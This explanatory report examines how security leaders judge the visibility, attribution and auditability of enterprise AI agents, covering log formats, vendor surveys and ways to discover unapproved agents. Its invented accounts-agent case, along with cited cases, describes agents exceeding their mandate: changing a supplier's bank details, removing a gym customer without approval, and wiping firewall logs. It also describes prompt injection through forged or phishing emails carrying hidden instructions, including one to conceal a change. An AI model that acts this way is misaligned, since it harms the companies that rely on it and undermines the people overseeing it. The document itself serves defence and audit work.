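# Security leaders' concerns about deploying AI agents: seeing what agents do, telling them from people, and auditing the record

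## What an agent does inside a company, and why ordinary logs lose track of it

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, with some freedom to choose the steps. Companies give agents office work that used to require an employee to use several programs in turn, such as answering a customer, compiling a report or following up on an unpaid invoice. An agent needs access to the company's systems to do this work, and the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organisation's information security, often decides whether to grant it.

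Many CISOs hesitate to deploy AI agents. They want to know which agents are running and what they do, whether an agent or a person took a given action, and whether the record would stand up in an investigation or audit. The answers depend on the traces that agents leave in other systems, and those traces are often less detailed than one would expect.

### From a request to a log entry

In an invented example, Helen Marsh, who works in accounts payable, asks her company's accounts agent to get an overdue invoice from a supplier, Brandt Paper, settled. The agent searches her mail and finds the invoice, along with a later message, forged to look as if it came from Brandt, that gives a new bank account. It queries the finance system, where the invoice is still open and the old account is on file. It changes Brandt's bank details to the new ones, then emails the payments desk to request payment.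 Nine days later Brandt's bookkeeper rings to ask where the money is.

The important step is the change of bank details. The language model only produces text, in this case a request in a fixed format to use the supplier-update tool with a particular supplier number and account number. This request is known as a tool call. An ordinary program wrapped around the model sends it to the finance system with a credential, so the model never contacts that system directly. The finance system checks the credential, makes the change, records it in its log and returns a result, which the program passes to the model so that it can propose the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same loop, with the agent going back to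 the model several times before it finishes.

The finance system makes two checks on the credential. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. After authentication, the caller usually carries an access token, a short digital credential that identifies the caller and states its rights. The token may represent a person, such as Marsh, or a service account, which is a login that belongs to software and that several programs often share.

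The finance system's log is an audit log, which NIST's security glossary defines as a chronological record of system activities. Larger companies copy logs from many systems into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where the security team can search them, but they don't copy every log. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, co-written by the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, suggests that organisations weigh what each type of log reveals against the cost of keeping and analysing it.

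The finance system receives only a request and a token. Marsh's sentence, the forged message and whatever reasoning led the model to trust it are elsewhere, on the mail server or in the agent's own program. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* points out that the person who wanted something done and the software that did it may not share a device, a network address or even a system. Auth0 sells login software, so it has a commercial interest here, but the description fits our invented company well enough.

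### One change, three log lines

What the finance system writes about the change depends on the credential that the agent carried. Suppose the agent works with Marsh's own login. With only the relevant fields, the entry looks like this:

```
2026-09-14 10:42:07  user=h.marsh  action=change_bank_details  supplier=2093
```

An investigator can conclude only that someone or something with Marsh's login changed the details at 10:42. The log would contain the same line if Marsh had made the change herself or a thief had used her password, so neither she nor the company can use it to prove whether she did it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this "a black hole for accountability and forensics". The problem is worst for transactions that a party must not be able to deny afterwards. *Back to the Future*, by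 two NIST staff members, gives payments and health data as examples, and observes that handing one's own credentials to an agent has quickly become common.

Now suppose that the agent uses a shared service account:

```
2026-09-14 10:42:07  user=svc-finance  action=change_bank_details  supplier=2093
```

The log entry doesn't name Marsh. It shows only that something with the `svc-finance` credentials made the change, and at this company that could be the accounts agent or the nightly job that imports invoices. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* calls such an entry "almost no information at all". That is a little harsh, since the entry does rule out an employee's ordinary login. If nobody ever used the account by hand, it would also rule out a person at a keyboard. But documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes a lowest stage of maturity at which agents and people use some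 of the same roles, and an entry under a shared role can't rule out a person.

In the remaining set-up the agent has an identity of its own, linked to the employee for whom it works:

```
2026-09-14 10:42:07  user=accounts-agent  on_behalf_of=h.marsh  action=change_bank_details  supplier=2093
```

Here the investigator can conclude that the accounts agent made the change while acting for Marsh, provided the credential (a delegation token, for instance) keeps the two identities separate. AWS already produces something close to this. In a sample log entry it published, a developer's role appears as the identity, and an extra field, `invokedBy`, contains the name of the AWS server that passed the request on. The server connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. The field identifies the server but not the agent behind it, and it doesn't appear when an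 agent runs a command directly instead of going through the server.

Even a flawless entry of this kind shows only that the agent was working for Marsh, not that she wanted the action it took. She asked for an invoice to be settled, and it is unclear whether that covered changing a supplier's bank account. When a person fills in a form and clicks "save", the click is fairly clear evidence of what the person meant to do, as South notes, but a loosely worded request leaves the agent to work out how far its authority goes.

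Even a log that names the right agent can hide an attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case close to Marsh's. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it modifies contracts and approves payments. Because every action is logged under a trusted agent's identity, the logs "appear legitimate", and the company takes longer to notice.

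### Why thin logs were good enough for scripts

Arguably, little of this is new. Companies have long run scripts under service accounts, and log entries for those scripts didn't name a responsible employee either. The two NIST staff members describe many of the identity problems around agents as decades old. South also concedes that, to the system receiving its requests, an agent is a client program like any other.

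The old arrangement worked tolerably because the script's source code supplied what the log left out. If the nightly import job had changed Brandt's bank details, somebody could have opened the code, found the line responsible and traced the account number to the file it came from. An agent's code doesn't explain its actions in this way. AWS argues that engineers can read a conventional application, list every call it will make and grant permission for exactly those calls, but an agent's code shows only which tools it has, not which ones it will use. Similarly, the accounts agent's code shows that it was able to change bank details, but not why it did so on that Monday morning. A second run of the same request might go differently, perhaps with the agent stopping to ask Marsh about the new account.

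An agent will sometimes take steps that nobody anticipated. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. This is a single press report, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but an agent told to get an invoice paid could similarly change bank details that were blocking the payment.

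Content that the agent reads can also redirect it. The import job treats a supplier's email as data and does only what the programmer wrote. A language model receives both Marsh's request and the supplier's email as text, so it can follow a sentence in the email as if it were an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email containing instructions that get an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

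The forged message from Brandt may simply have stated a false account number, which could have fooled a human clerk just as well. Or it may have contained an instruction, in white type that Marsh couldn't see, for any assistant reading it to update the supplier's record and not mention the change. These incidents call for different remedies, but the finance system's log entry would be the same for both.

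### Visibility, attribution and auditability

The CISO's concerns are visibility, attribution and auditability. Visibility means knowing which agents exist, what they can reach and what they are doing. Attribution means establishing which agent or person performed an action, and on whose authority. Auditability means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct actions, check them against policy and assign responsibility.

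That last definition follows *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes auditability from auditing, the work of going through the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability more narrowly, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under either definition, having a log is not enough. NIST's *audit trail* entry similarly requires a record sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from beginning to end.

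These are separate problems, as the Brandt invoice shows, so one purchase won't solve them all. Throughout the example, the company requires a second employee to approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

Suppose the accounts department set up the agent by itself in the spring. The finance system's administrator gave the agent its own identity and made sure that the log was complete and that nobody could alter it. Attribution and auditability both hold, since anyone who opens the log will find the agent, Marsh and the missing approval. But visibility has failed, because a program that could redirect supplier payments ran for months without the security team knowing it existed, and nobody had a reason to open the log until Brandt's bookkeeper rang.

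In another case, the security team has a full list of agents and a live display of what each is working on. At 10:42 the display shows the accounts agent working in the finance system, but the agent is using Marsh's login, and Marsh has the system open too. The log contains the old account number, the new one and an empty approval field, and again nobody can tamper with it. An auditor can reconstruct the change and find that it broke the rule, but cannot tell whether Marsh or the agent made it, so attribution has failed. Auditability has also suffered under the definition of Nian and colleagues, which includes assigning responsibility, so the two concerns overlap there. The change is still auditable in the narrower sense of the Singapore document.

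Auditability fails alone when the agent is on the security team's list and the log entry names both the agent and Marsh, but the entry has no approval field. People can then tell who changed the bank details and for whom, but they cannot determine from the record whether a second employee approved the change. Nian and colleagues treat this as a separate audit outcome, called undecidable, in which nobody can establish whether the system kept the rule or broke it. Logging more events would not help if they all lacked the same field.

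A record that someone can rewrite is a worse audit failure than one with missing fields, because the damage from missing fields is contained. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the permissions. If the accounts agent or an attacker could do the same to the finance system's log, the entry naming the agent and Marsh would be no more trustworthy than the rest of the file. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions and argue that each can fail while the others hold, but they also treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for the other four.

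## What security leaders report, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Most of the evidence on how many real companies share the problems of Marsh's employer comes from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that promotes good practice in cloud computing, ran three of the main ones for companies that sell identity or security software for agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on the survey for Aembit. The Alliance published the results for Strata Identity in February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and those for Token Security in April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Two more surveys went only to senior security staff. Okta, the login-software company that owns Auth0, published one as *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The security company Trellix ran the other, which Help Net Security covers in *Most companies count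 AI agents as insiders*.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 68% can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata Identity | 285 IT and security professionals | September and October 2025 | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions in all environments |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year |
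| Okta | 306 CISOs and other security executives | Finalised June 2026 | 47% are confident that they can identify all their agents |
| Trellix, in Help Net Security | 600 CISOs | August and September 2026 | 79% say AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate |

These numbers look alarming, but several of them mean less than they seem to once the question behind them is known.

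### What the questions asked

Aembit's survey asked how clearly respondents could distinguish agents' actions from people's, and 32% answered "very clearly". The 68% is everyone else, so it presumably includes people who can usually tell the two apart as well as people who never can. Baron keeps the word "very" in the detailed findings but drops it from the executive summary. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also omits it. ITPro's headline, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, refers to workers instead of organisations and drops "clearly" as well. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) kept the original wording. In addition, 18% of the respondents said that their organisations used no agents. If they also answered this question, some of the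 68% had no agent actions to distinguish.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator. Only 25% agreed strongly, so this conflicts less with the previous result than the 69% suggests. The Strata survey covered much the same subject with different answer choices. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments, 46% could do so in some, 9% couldn't at all and 16% were unsure.

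The surveys agree fairly well when only the strongest answers are compared. Those answers drew 25% and 28% of respondents on tracing, and 32% on telling agents from people. Okta's 47% also falls below 30% when only those who "strongly agree" are counted. So perhaps a quarter to a third of organisations claim to have fully solved the problem, and many of the others claim to have partly solved it. Partial tracing may be enough for a company whose agents mostly summarise documents, but it is little use to Marsh's employer if tracing doesn't work in the finance system.

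Baron's figures on how agents log in are probably more dependable than those on confidence, because they concern a fact about the set-up. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Those arrangements produce the two uninformative log entries in the Brandt example. Respondents could choose several answers, and 52% reported workload identities (each issued to a piece of running software) while 36% gave agents identities of their own. A company in the 43% might therefore have one agent on a shared account and twenty with their own identities, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that are hard to identify.

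Okta overstates one of its results in a different way. Executives rated the statements "I know where my agents are", "I know what my agents can connect to" and "I know what my agents can do". Okta reports the 45% agreement with the last statement as confidence that they can authorise individual tool calls using clues about context and intent. But an executive could know what an agent can do without having a way to approve its tool calls one by one.

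The headline on the Token Security survey says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported that they had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, 41% of them more than once. An agent is no longer unknown once the security team discovers it, and a team that searches hard will find more agents than a team that never looks. The Alliance argues that the 82% contradicts the 68% of respondents who said they had strong visibility, but some of those respondents may be confident because they have been searching. The finding does support the more modest claim that agents often start work before the security team hears of them, as the accounts agent did in one version of our example.

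### Blaming the agent

Trellix asked about insider incidents, which start with someone who already has legitimate access to a company's systems. Respondents at the 587 companies that had one in the past year attributed an average of 43% of incidents to careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

It is hard to see how they arrived at that 28%. Attributing an incident to an agent means establishing that an agent, not an employee, was behind it, and the other surveys found widespread difficulty in doing this. In Trellix's own survey, 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. These findings don't strictly contradict the 28%, since a slow investigation can still reach the right answer and the surveys questioned different people. But the three shares add up to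 100%, as if each incident fit only one category, and many fit more than one. Marsh's employer could blame the changed bank details on a careless employee or on the agent that trusted a forged email.

The 28% figure could be too low or too high. Where agents use employees' logins, investigators may count an agent's mistakes as human ones, while a company eager to blame its new software would overstate the agents' share. I would treat the figure as an impression and put somewhat more weight on the 79% who find investigations slower and more complicated, since they are describing their own work. Their answers don't show how much slower the investigations are.

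Other research on insider incidents shows how much such numbers depend on definitions. Trellix's respondents said it took about seven hours to detect an incident and another eight to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, which covers a report by the security company DTEX, gives an average of 67 days to contain one. Among Trellix's respondents, 78% include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, while 19% of DTEX's classify agents as equivalent to human insiders.

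### Who paid and who answered

All the sponsors in the table sell security products. Aembit, Strata and Token each paid for their survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Token's survey found undiscovered agents, which the company sells software to discover. Aembit, whose survey found that agents lacked clear identities, sells identity and access management for agents. Okta's report recommends Okta's product for managing agents. BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks* reported that Darktrace, another security company, released a survey on the same day as a product for monitoring AI tools and agents.

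A sponsor can influence which questions are asked, and whether "somewhat" counts as a yes or a no in the headline, without anyone making up the numbers. Results can also differ considerably even when the same body does the fieldwork. The estimated share of organisations that had an agent-related incident in the past year was 65% in the Token survey and 47% in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which reports 445 responses from late 2025 to a survey for Zenity, a seller of agent-security software. Incidents may have become more common in the few months between the two surveys, but the difference could equally come from the samples or the wording.

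The Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals in general, so CISOs might have answered differently. In describing the method, Baron doesn't explain how the Alliance recruited respondents. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about ±6.5 percentage points, and an online survey on agent identity may well attract people who are having trouble with agent identity.

The Trellix and Okta surveys come closer to sampling security leaders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* (2026) says an independent research agency surveyed CISOs or senior security officers for Trellix. Okta screened its non-CISO respondents for responsibility over security policy or incident response. However, Okta's national comparisons are shaky because the samples are small. Americans made up 14.1% of its 306 respondents, or about 43 people, so the 74% of US respondents who struggle with visibility into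 AI identities are about 32 people.

### Whether the concerns block deployment

Many companies with these worries have deployed agents anyway. The Alliance's press release on the Aembit survey puts the share of organisations using agents in production (for real work, not tests) at 85%. That is slightly too high, because it counts everyone except the 15% who said that agents were not in production. In the same survey, 18% used no agents at all, so the true figure can't be above 82%.

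Other surveys give much lower figures. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), supported by the network-security company Netskope, surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals. Only 33% said they used agentic AI in production, 24% on a limited scale and 9% at full scale. Sampling error can't explain so large a gap. The definition of an agent probably explains much of it, since this survey specified AI "that pursues goals independently", while Aembit's included task automation, research and coding assistants. Another 23% chose "shadow usage", meaning use without approval, and some of that may be in production too.

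The claim that 43% of IT leaders regard security as the top barrier to expanding their use of agents appears in what reads like an advertisement for JumpCloud, an identity-management company, above IT Brew's article *AI cyber threats require oversight, guidance*. JumpCloud does say that security ranked first among the obstacles in its survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. In an earlier JumpCloud survey, 26% named security as the single biggest barrier, according to Channel Insider's *JumpCloud Report Finds AI Agent Security Gaps Widening*.

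The samples in JumpCloud's two surveys probably differ, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that security is becoming a bigger obstacle. In the earlier survey, *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), 72% of about 250 respondents reported agents in production. JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026) gives just over six in ten for the later one, and companies are unlikely to have withdrawn agents on that scale in a few months. In any case, companies that already use agents can still report a barrier to expansion.

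Few organisations seem to block AI agents outright. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 10% said their organisation prohibited agentic AI, and some of those bans may have had little to do with logs or identity. Okta found that 48% see poor visibility of AI identities as a barrier to securing AI. A company can face that barrier long after deployment, so the figure does not show that projects were blocked.

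The evidence that concerns slow companies down is stronger, if imprecise. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), a January study of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. The figure doesn't measure the length of the delay, which could have been two weeks for a security review or a year.

Many companies also restrict their agents. Another 34% in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey kept agents to experiments or a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Many companies that use agents for real work limit what they may do alone. In the Token survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks autonomously but had a person review riskier actions, and 13% reported fully autonomous operation. In the Strata survey, 62% said financial transactions needed human approval, and 68% said changes to systems did. Either rule might have stopped the change to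 Brandt's bank details, depending on how the company classified it. The Alliance regards such approvals as a bottleneck that slows adoption.

A security team's refusal doesn't necessarily keep agents out. In the Zenity survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Cybersecurity Insiders argues that bans often lead people to use agents secretly, citing the 10% of respondents who reported bans and the 23% who reported unapproved use. But the answers to that question add up to 100%, so each respondent evidently chose just one, and the figures can't show whether companies with bans have more unapproved agents than those without. The argument may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

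In the same survey, however, 34% named business pressure to adopt AI faster than security could follow as a barrier to securing it. JumpCloud reports that the share of organisations requiring human review has fallen to 23%, though the doubts about comparing its samples apply here too. Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* (2026) describes a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security company Arkose Labs. In that survey, 97% expected a material agent-driven security or fraud incident within twelve months, while their organisations devoted roughly 6% of security budgets to the risk. On this evidence, security concerns often affect how quickly companies add agents and what those agents are allowed to do, but less often stop companies from using agents at all.

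### Who answers for an agent

A CISO can be held to account for agents that another department controls. In Baron's survey, 28% said the security team was the primary owner of agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% a specialist identity team. Another 9% had no clear owner. When an agent did something unintended, 28% would hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% chose the employee who had set the agent to work. A separate release from JumpCloud found that 17% of organisations had a designated security leader accountable for agents' actions, while in 51%, IT teams alone were accountable.

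In the Trellix survey, 92% of CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69% were concerned about their own liability. The survey covered insider incidents of every kind, and respondents attributed most of them to people, so the 69% doesn't measure concern about agents alone. Help Net Security does link liability concerns to agents, arguing that an agent can make decisions no individual approved, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for the outcome. Boards may not be much help, since 74% of CISOs in the Trellix survey thought their board lacked a clear understanding of insider risk, and only 31% in Okta's survey felt fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk was acceptable.

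ITWeb (2026) reports that Samantha Rule, the CISO of the investment manager Ninety One, spoke about agents at a security conference in Cape Town. She said companies should have clear proof of five things for every privileged action: who is acting (identity), on whose mandate (authority), what the action is meant to achieve (intent), what triggered it (chain of custody), and who can review it (accountability). A company without these answers, she said, was trusting "something that cannot be verified". She added that she was dealing with the problem herself.

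The best of the three log entries in the Brandt example covers identity and at least part of authority from Rule's list, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere for intent and chain of custody. Rule also quoted statistics, including that 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected agent incident in the past year. ITWeb names no source for that figure, which is well above both of the Alliance's. Her list is more useful than the statistics because a company can check its own records against it.

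Phil Venables, a former CISO of Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, doesn't think agents require a separate programme, according to SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a commentary by the head of an insider-risk company that had hosted him at its stand. For people and agents alike, he thinks a company should ask what the identity does and whether anyone should care. Rule would partly agree, because she wants the same rules on identity, authority and accountability to apply when an agent takes over a person's task. But a shared programme needs separate records, because the security team can't judge whether an agent is behaving oddly if its actions are mixed in with Marsh's.

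Better records wouldn't settle every objection, either. When Baron's respondents described their concerns in their own words, they mentioned excessive permissions most often (24%), ahead of poor visibility into agents' behaviour (19%). Among the executives in Okta's survey who were fully confident they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about how much those agents could access.

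## Finding the agents that are already running

In one version of the Brandt example, the accounts agent ran for months without the security team knowing it existed. No single log reveals every such agent, so a security team has to combine several. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the vendor Resemble AI, recommends checking consent logs first, then personal API keys, then network traffic. Software on employees' computers and the registries of agent platforms can reveal some of the agents those three checks miss.

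### Consent logs and API keys

Employees usually connect an agent to a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use data in another without receiving the user's password. The employee sees a list of requested permissions and accepts them. The identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins, then records the consent and issues a token for the agent.

In *ChatGPT in your inbox?*, Graeber examines such a record from Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. On 2 December 2025 a test user connected ChatGPT and allowed it to read email. Entra wrote one entry for the new application and another for the consent, linked by a correlation number. Together the entries show the user, application, permissions, time and network address. They also identify the organisation that owns the application, so a reviewer can tell outside products from Microsoft's and the company's own.

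To keep the volume manageable, Graeber looks only for consents by ordinary users to outside applications that are new to the company and have a commonly abused permission, such as reading mail. This filter is better suited to detecting attacks than to taking inventory, because it flags the first employee who connects an application but misses later ones, when the application is no longer new. An inventory should include every grant.

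A consent entry doesn't prove that the application is an agent, since a calendar add-on with no AI in it creates the same entry. The log also covers only grants made through the company's identity provider, so if an employee gives an agent access to a sales system through that system's own login, Entra has no record of it. Okta's *Shadow AI apps* describes a plug-in that records such grants as employees make them, but only in browsers the company manages.

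Personal API keys are harder to find because creating one involves no consent screen and leaves no entry at the identity provider. An API key is a secret string that a user generates in an application's settings, and software that holds it can use the application on the user's account. Ahmed would search the audit logs of the main business applications for new keys and then check what each key does. Each application needs a separate search, so it would make sense for Marsh's employer to start with the finance system.

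### Network traffic and laptops

Most agents send requests to a model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and those requests appear in the logs of the organization's web gateway. Ahmed looks for machines that contact a model provider without a business reason. Canale and Soulis (2026) describe the gaps in this method in *Detecting Shadow AI*. The log shows the connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look identical if they use the same provider. A laptop at home may bypass the gateway, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Some agents also go through a reseller or relay whose name isn't in the catalogue of known AI services.

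Software installed on the laptop can detect more. A preview feature in Microsoft's Defender security product recognises just over twenty named agents and extensions, including Claude Code, ChatGPT's desktop application and OpenClaw. For each one, it records the version, device, user, date first seen and any tool servers it can detect. The feature works only on enrolled Windows devices with the right licence, and it would miss a script that an analyst wrote because it recognises only listed products.

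Canale and Soulis built a program, Agent Detector, to catch these home-made agents as well. Its main rule flags a program that is connected to a known model service and has also started a command shell. In their tests, two simpler rules that ignored which service the program was connected to each flagged four of nine harmless programs, including an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine, and it caught each of the 12 test agents in at least three of five runs.

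Those results make the detector look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They tested artificial agents on one laptop, changed two rules after seeing earlier results, and scanned within seconds of each agent starting. When they scanned at random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, 15 of 40 scans found it. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds and another inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. A long-lived connection to a provider that shares internet addresses with unrelated services became unidentifiable within five minutes, because Windows keeps the provider's name only briefly. The detector is meant to run hourly, so one clean scan is weak evidence that a laptop has no agents.

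### Registries and purchased software

Cloud and agent platforms keep registries of the agents that people build on them. AWS (2026) made its registry generally available in August. The registry automatically detects agents that use AWS's AgentCore service, but somebody has to add others by hand or from a web address. Microsoft lists agents from its building tools in the Microsoft 365 admin centre and can scan connected outside platforms. It shows unpublished drafts from only one of those tools, Copilot Studio, and warns that counts may differ slightly between its systems.

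Products that promise a combined view of agents still depend on separate sources. Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents* takes browser grants from its plug-in, local agents from CrowdStrike's endpoint software, and platform-built agents from Salesforce and Copilot Studio. A company that lacks one of these integrations has an incomplete list of agents.

Agents built into purchased software can escape all the searches described so far. Suppose the supplier of Marsh's finance system adds an agent in a routine update. No employee grants consent, the agent runs on the supplier's servers, and the traffic goes to an address the company has used for years. This is probably common. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which draws on the Token Security survey, lists business software with built-in automation among the places where respondents most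 often discovered unknown agents. The practical remedy is to ask suppliers about agents and require them by contract to give notice before switching one on.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Suppose Marsh's employer finds 120 agents in its consent logs and 90 in its network logs, and 60 of them appear in both. It has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The overlap gives an estimate of how many it missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. The network logs contained 60 of the 120 agents from the consent logs, or half. If they contain half of all agents, the 90 agents in them are half of the total:

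120 × 90 / 60 = 180

On this estimate, about 30 agents are still undiscovered. Chance alone puts a margin of roughly 18 either way on the total.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an agent in the consent logs is as likely as any other agent to be in the network logs. If the same agents tend to appear in both, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The extreme case is an agent that neither log can record, such as the one in the finance system's update. If there were 40 of those, the true total would be 220, but the formula would still give 180.

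The estimate is too high if agents in one log tend to be absent from the other. An assistant hosted by its vendor needs consent to read Marsh's mail but contacts its model from the vendor's servers, so it doesn't appear in the company's network logs. A script on an office computer may use an API key and appear only in the network logs. Both kinds of error are likely in a real company, and they may not cancel out.

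The two lists also have to count agents in the same way. Microsoft's endpoint inventory defines an agent as a combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders is one entry. A consent record identifies a user and an application, while a network log may identify only a device. If these differences caused the team to miss ten of the 60 matches, the overlap would fall to 50 and the estimate would rise to 216.

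A third search, perhaps of the laptops, gives a rough check on the estimate of 180. If the estimate is right and the third search is independent of the others, about five in six of the agents it finds should already be on the list. If half of them are new, the company has far more agents than it thought.

### What an inventory entry must hold

An entry is useful if it lets someone decide whether the agent should have the access it has. For the accounts agent, it might look like this:

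| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named owner | Ian Dobbs, head of accounts payable |
| Purpose | Find overdue invoices and request payment |
| Model and version | Exact version, in use since 1 September 2026 |
| Credentials | Own login to the finance system; OAuth grant to Marsh's mailbox |
| Reachable systems | Email, finance system |
| Tools | Search mail, look up invoice, update supplier, send email |
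| Last review | 3 June 2026 |

Anyone reading this entry before the forged email arrived would have had two reasons to question the agent. Its tools let it change suppliers' bank details, which isn't part of its purpose. The model also changed in September, so the June review covered a different version. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* would also have the entry list who created the agent and whether it can communicate with other agents.

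Software can fill in part of the entry. For example, Microsoft records the model, version, tools and creation time of agents built on its platforms. A person still has to add what the agent is for and who is responsible for it.

The owner should be a named person, because someone has to answer when Brandt's bookkeeper calls. That person approves changes to the agent and can have it switched off. The user is often the wrong choice. Marsh, for example, gives the agent its tasks but has no say over what it is allowed to access. In the survey for Zenity, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) found that only 15% of organisations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. Recording an owner doesn't prevent anything if Dobbs never looks at the entry.

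### Why the list goes out of date

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine claims that static inventories "fail almost immediately". That may be an exaggeration, but agents lack the usual safeguards for employee accounts. When an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves, the personnel department normally tells IT. But a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system, as Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, points out in an interview with PCQuest. He recommends reconciliation, which means regularly comparing what each application contains with the company's central list.

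Organisations can also update the list between those comparisons, as events happen. They should add an entry when a new consent grant, API key or platform record appears, and the Cloud Security Alliance wants the creation of an agent to trigger a check of its ownership, purpose and permissions. They should review an agent again when its model, tools, credentials or reachable systems change, or when its owner moves to another job. Microsoft flags agents whose creators have left the organisation, which is one of the most common ways for an agent to lose its owner.

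An agent may start a sub-agent for part of a task and shut it down seconds later, so an hourly scan can miss it. Listing every sub-agent in the inventory would be impractical. It makes more sense to note in the parent agent's entry that it can start sub-agents and what they may access, and to record individual sub-agents in the activity log.

Agents can also leave behind scripts and automations, some of which call a model themselves. In a model by Canale and Soulis, every 100 unapproved tools generate ten more each month without human help, while the company retires five. The number of tools then grows by 5% a month even if employees add none. If the company retires 15 instead, the number levels off. These figures are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such tools generate new ones.

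The search methods also become outdated. An earlier version of Agent Detector reported traces of a GitHub Copilot command-line agent that wasn't installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same settings folder.

An incomplete inventory entry does the most harm when an agent is retired. If Marsh stops using an agent and deletes it from her laptop, its OAuth grant and any API keys can remain valid. Microsoft's *Detect and remediate illicit consent grants* warns that resetting a password or requiring a second login step doesn't stop a malicious outside application that already has consent. The same would be true of a forgotten application. Graeber gives one command to remove the grant and another to remove the application from the company's directory, but API keys have to be revoked in each system that issued them. The team can find those systems in the inventory's credentials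 field.

The company should keep the entry and mark it as retired. Microsoft says that deleting an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre permanently removes it from the inventory, along with its files. An investigator who wanted to know what the accounts agent could do on 14 September would then need a copy from elsewhere. Microsoft's Defender inventory may help, since it stores repeated snapshots of each agent.

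### Whether to block unapproved agents

A thorough search will turn up agents that nobody approved, and security specialists disagree about what to do with them.

The case for blocking is that the agent already has access, so each day of review prolongs the exposure. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes an agent that runs on an employee's own machine, loads add-on skills and can reach both local and cloud resources. Microsoft offers device policies that help stop such agents from running. Some harm is also hard to undo. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If Marsh's employer had blocked the accounts agent in the spring, the agent could not have changed Brandt's bank details in September.

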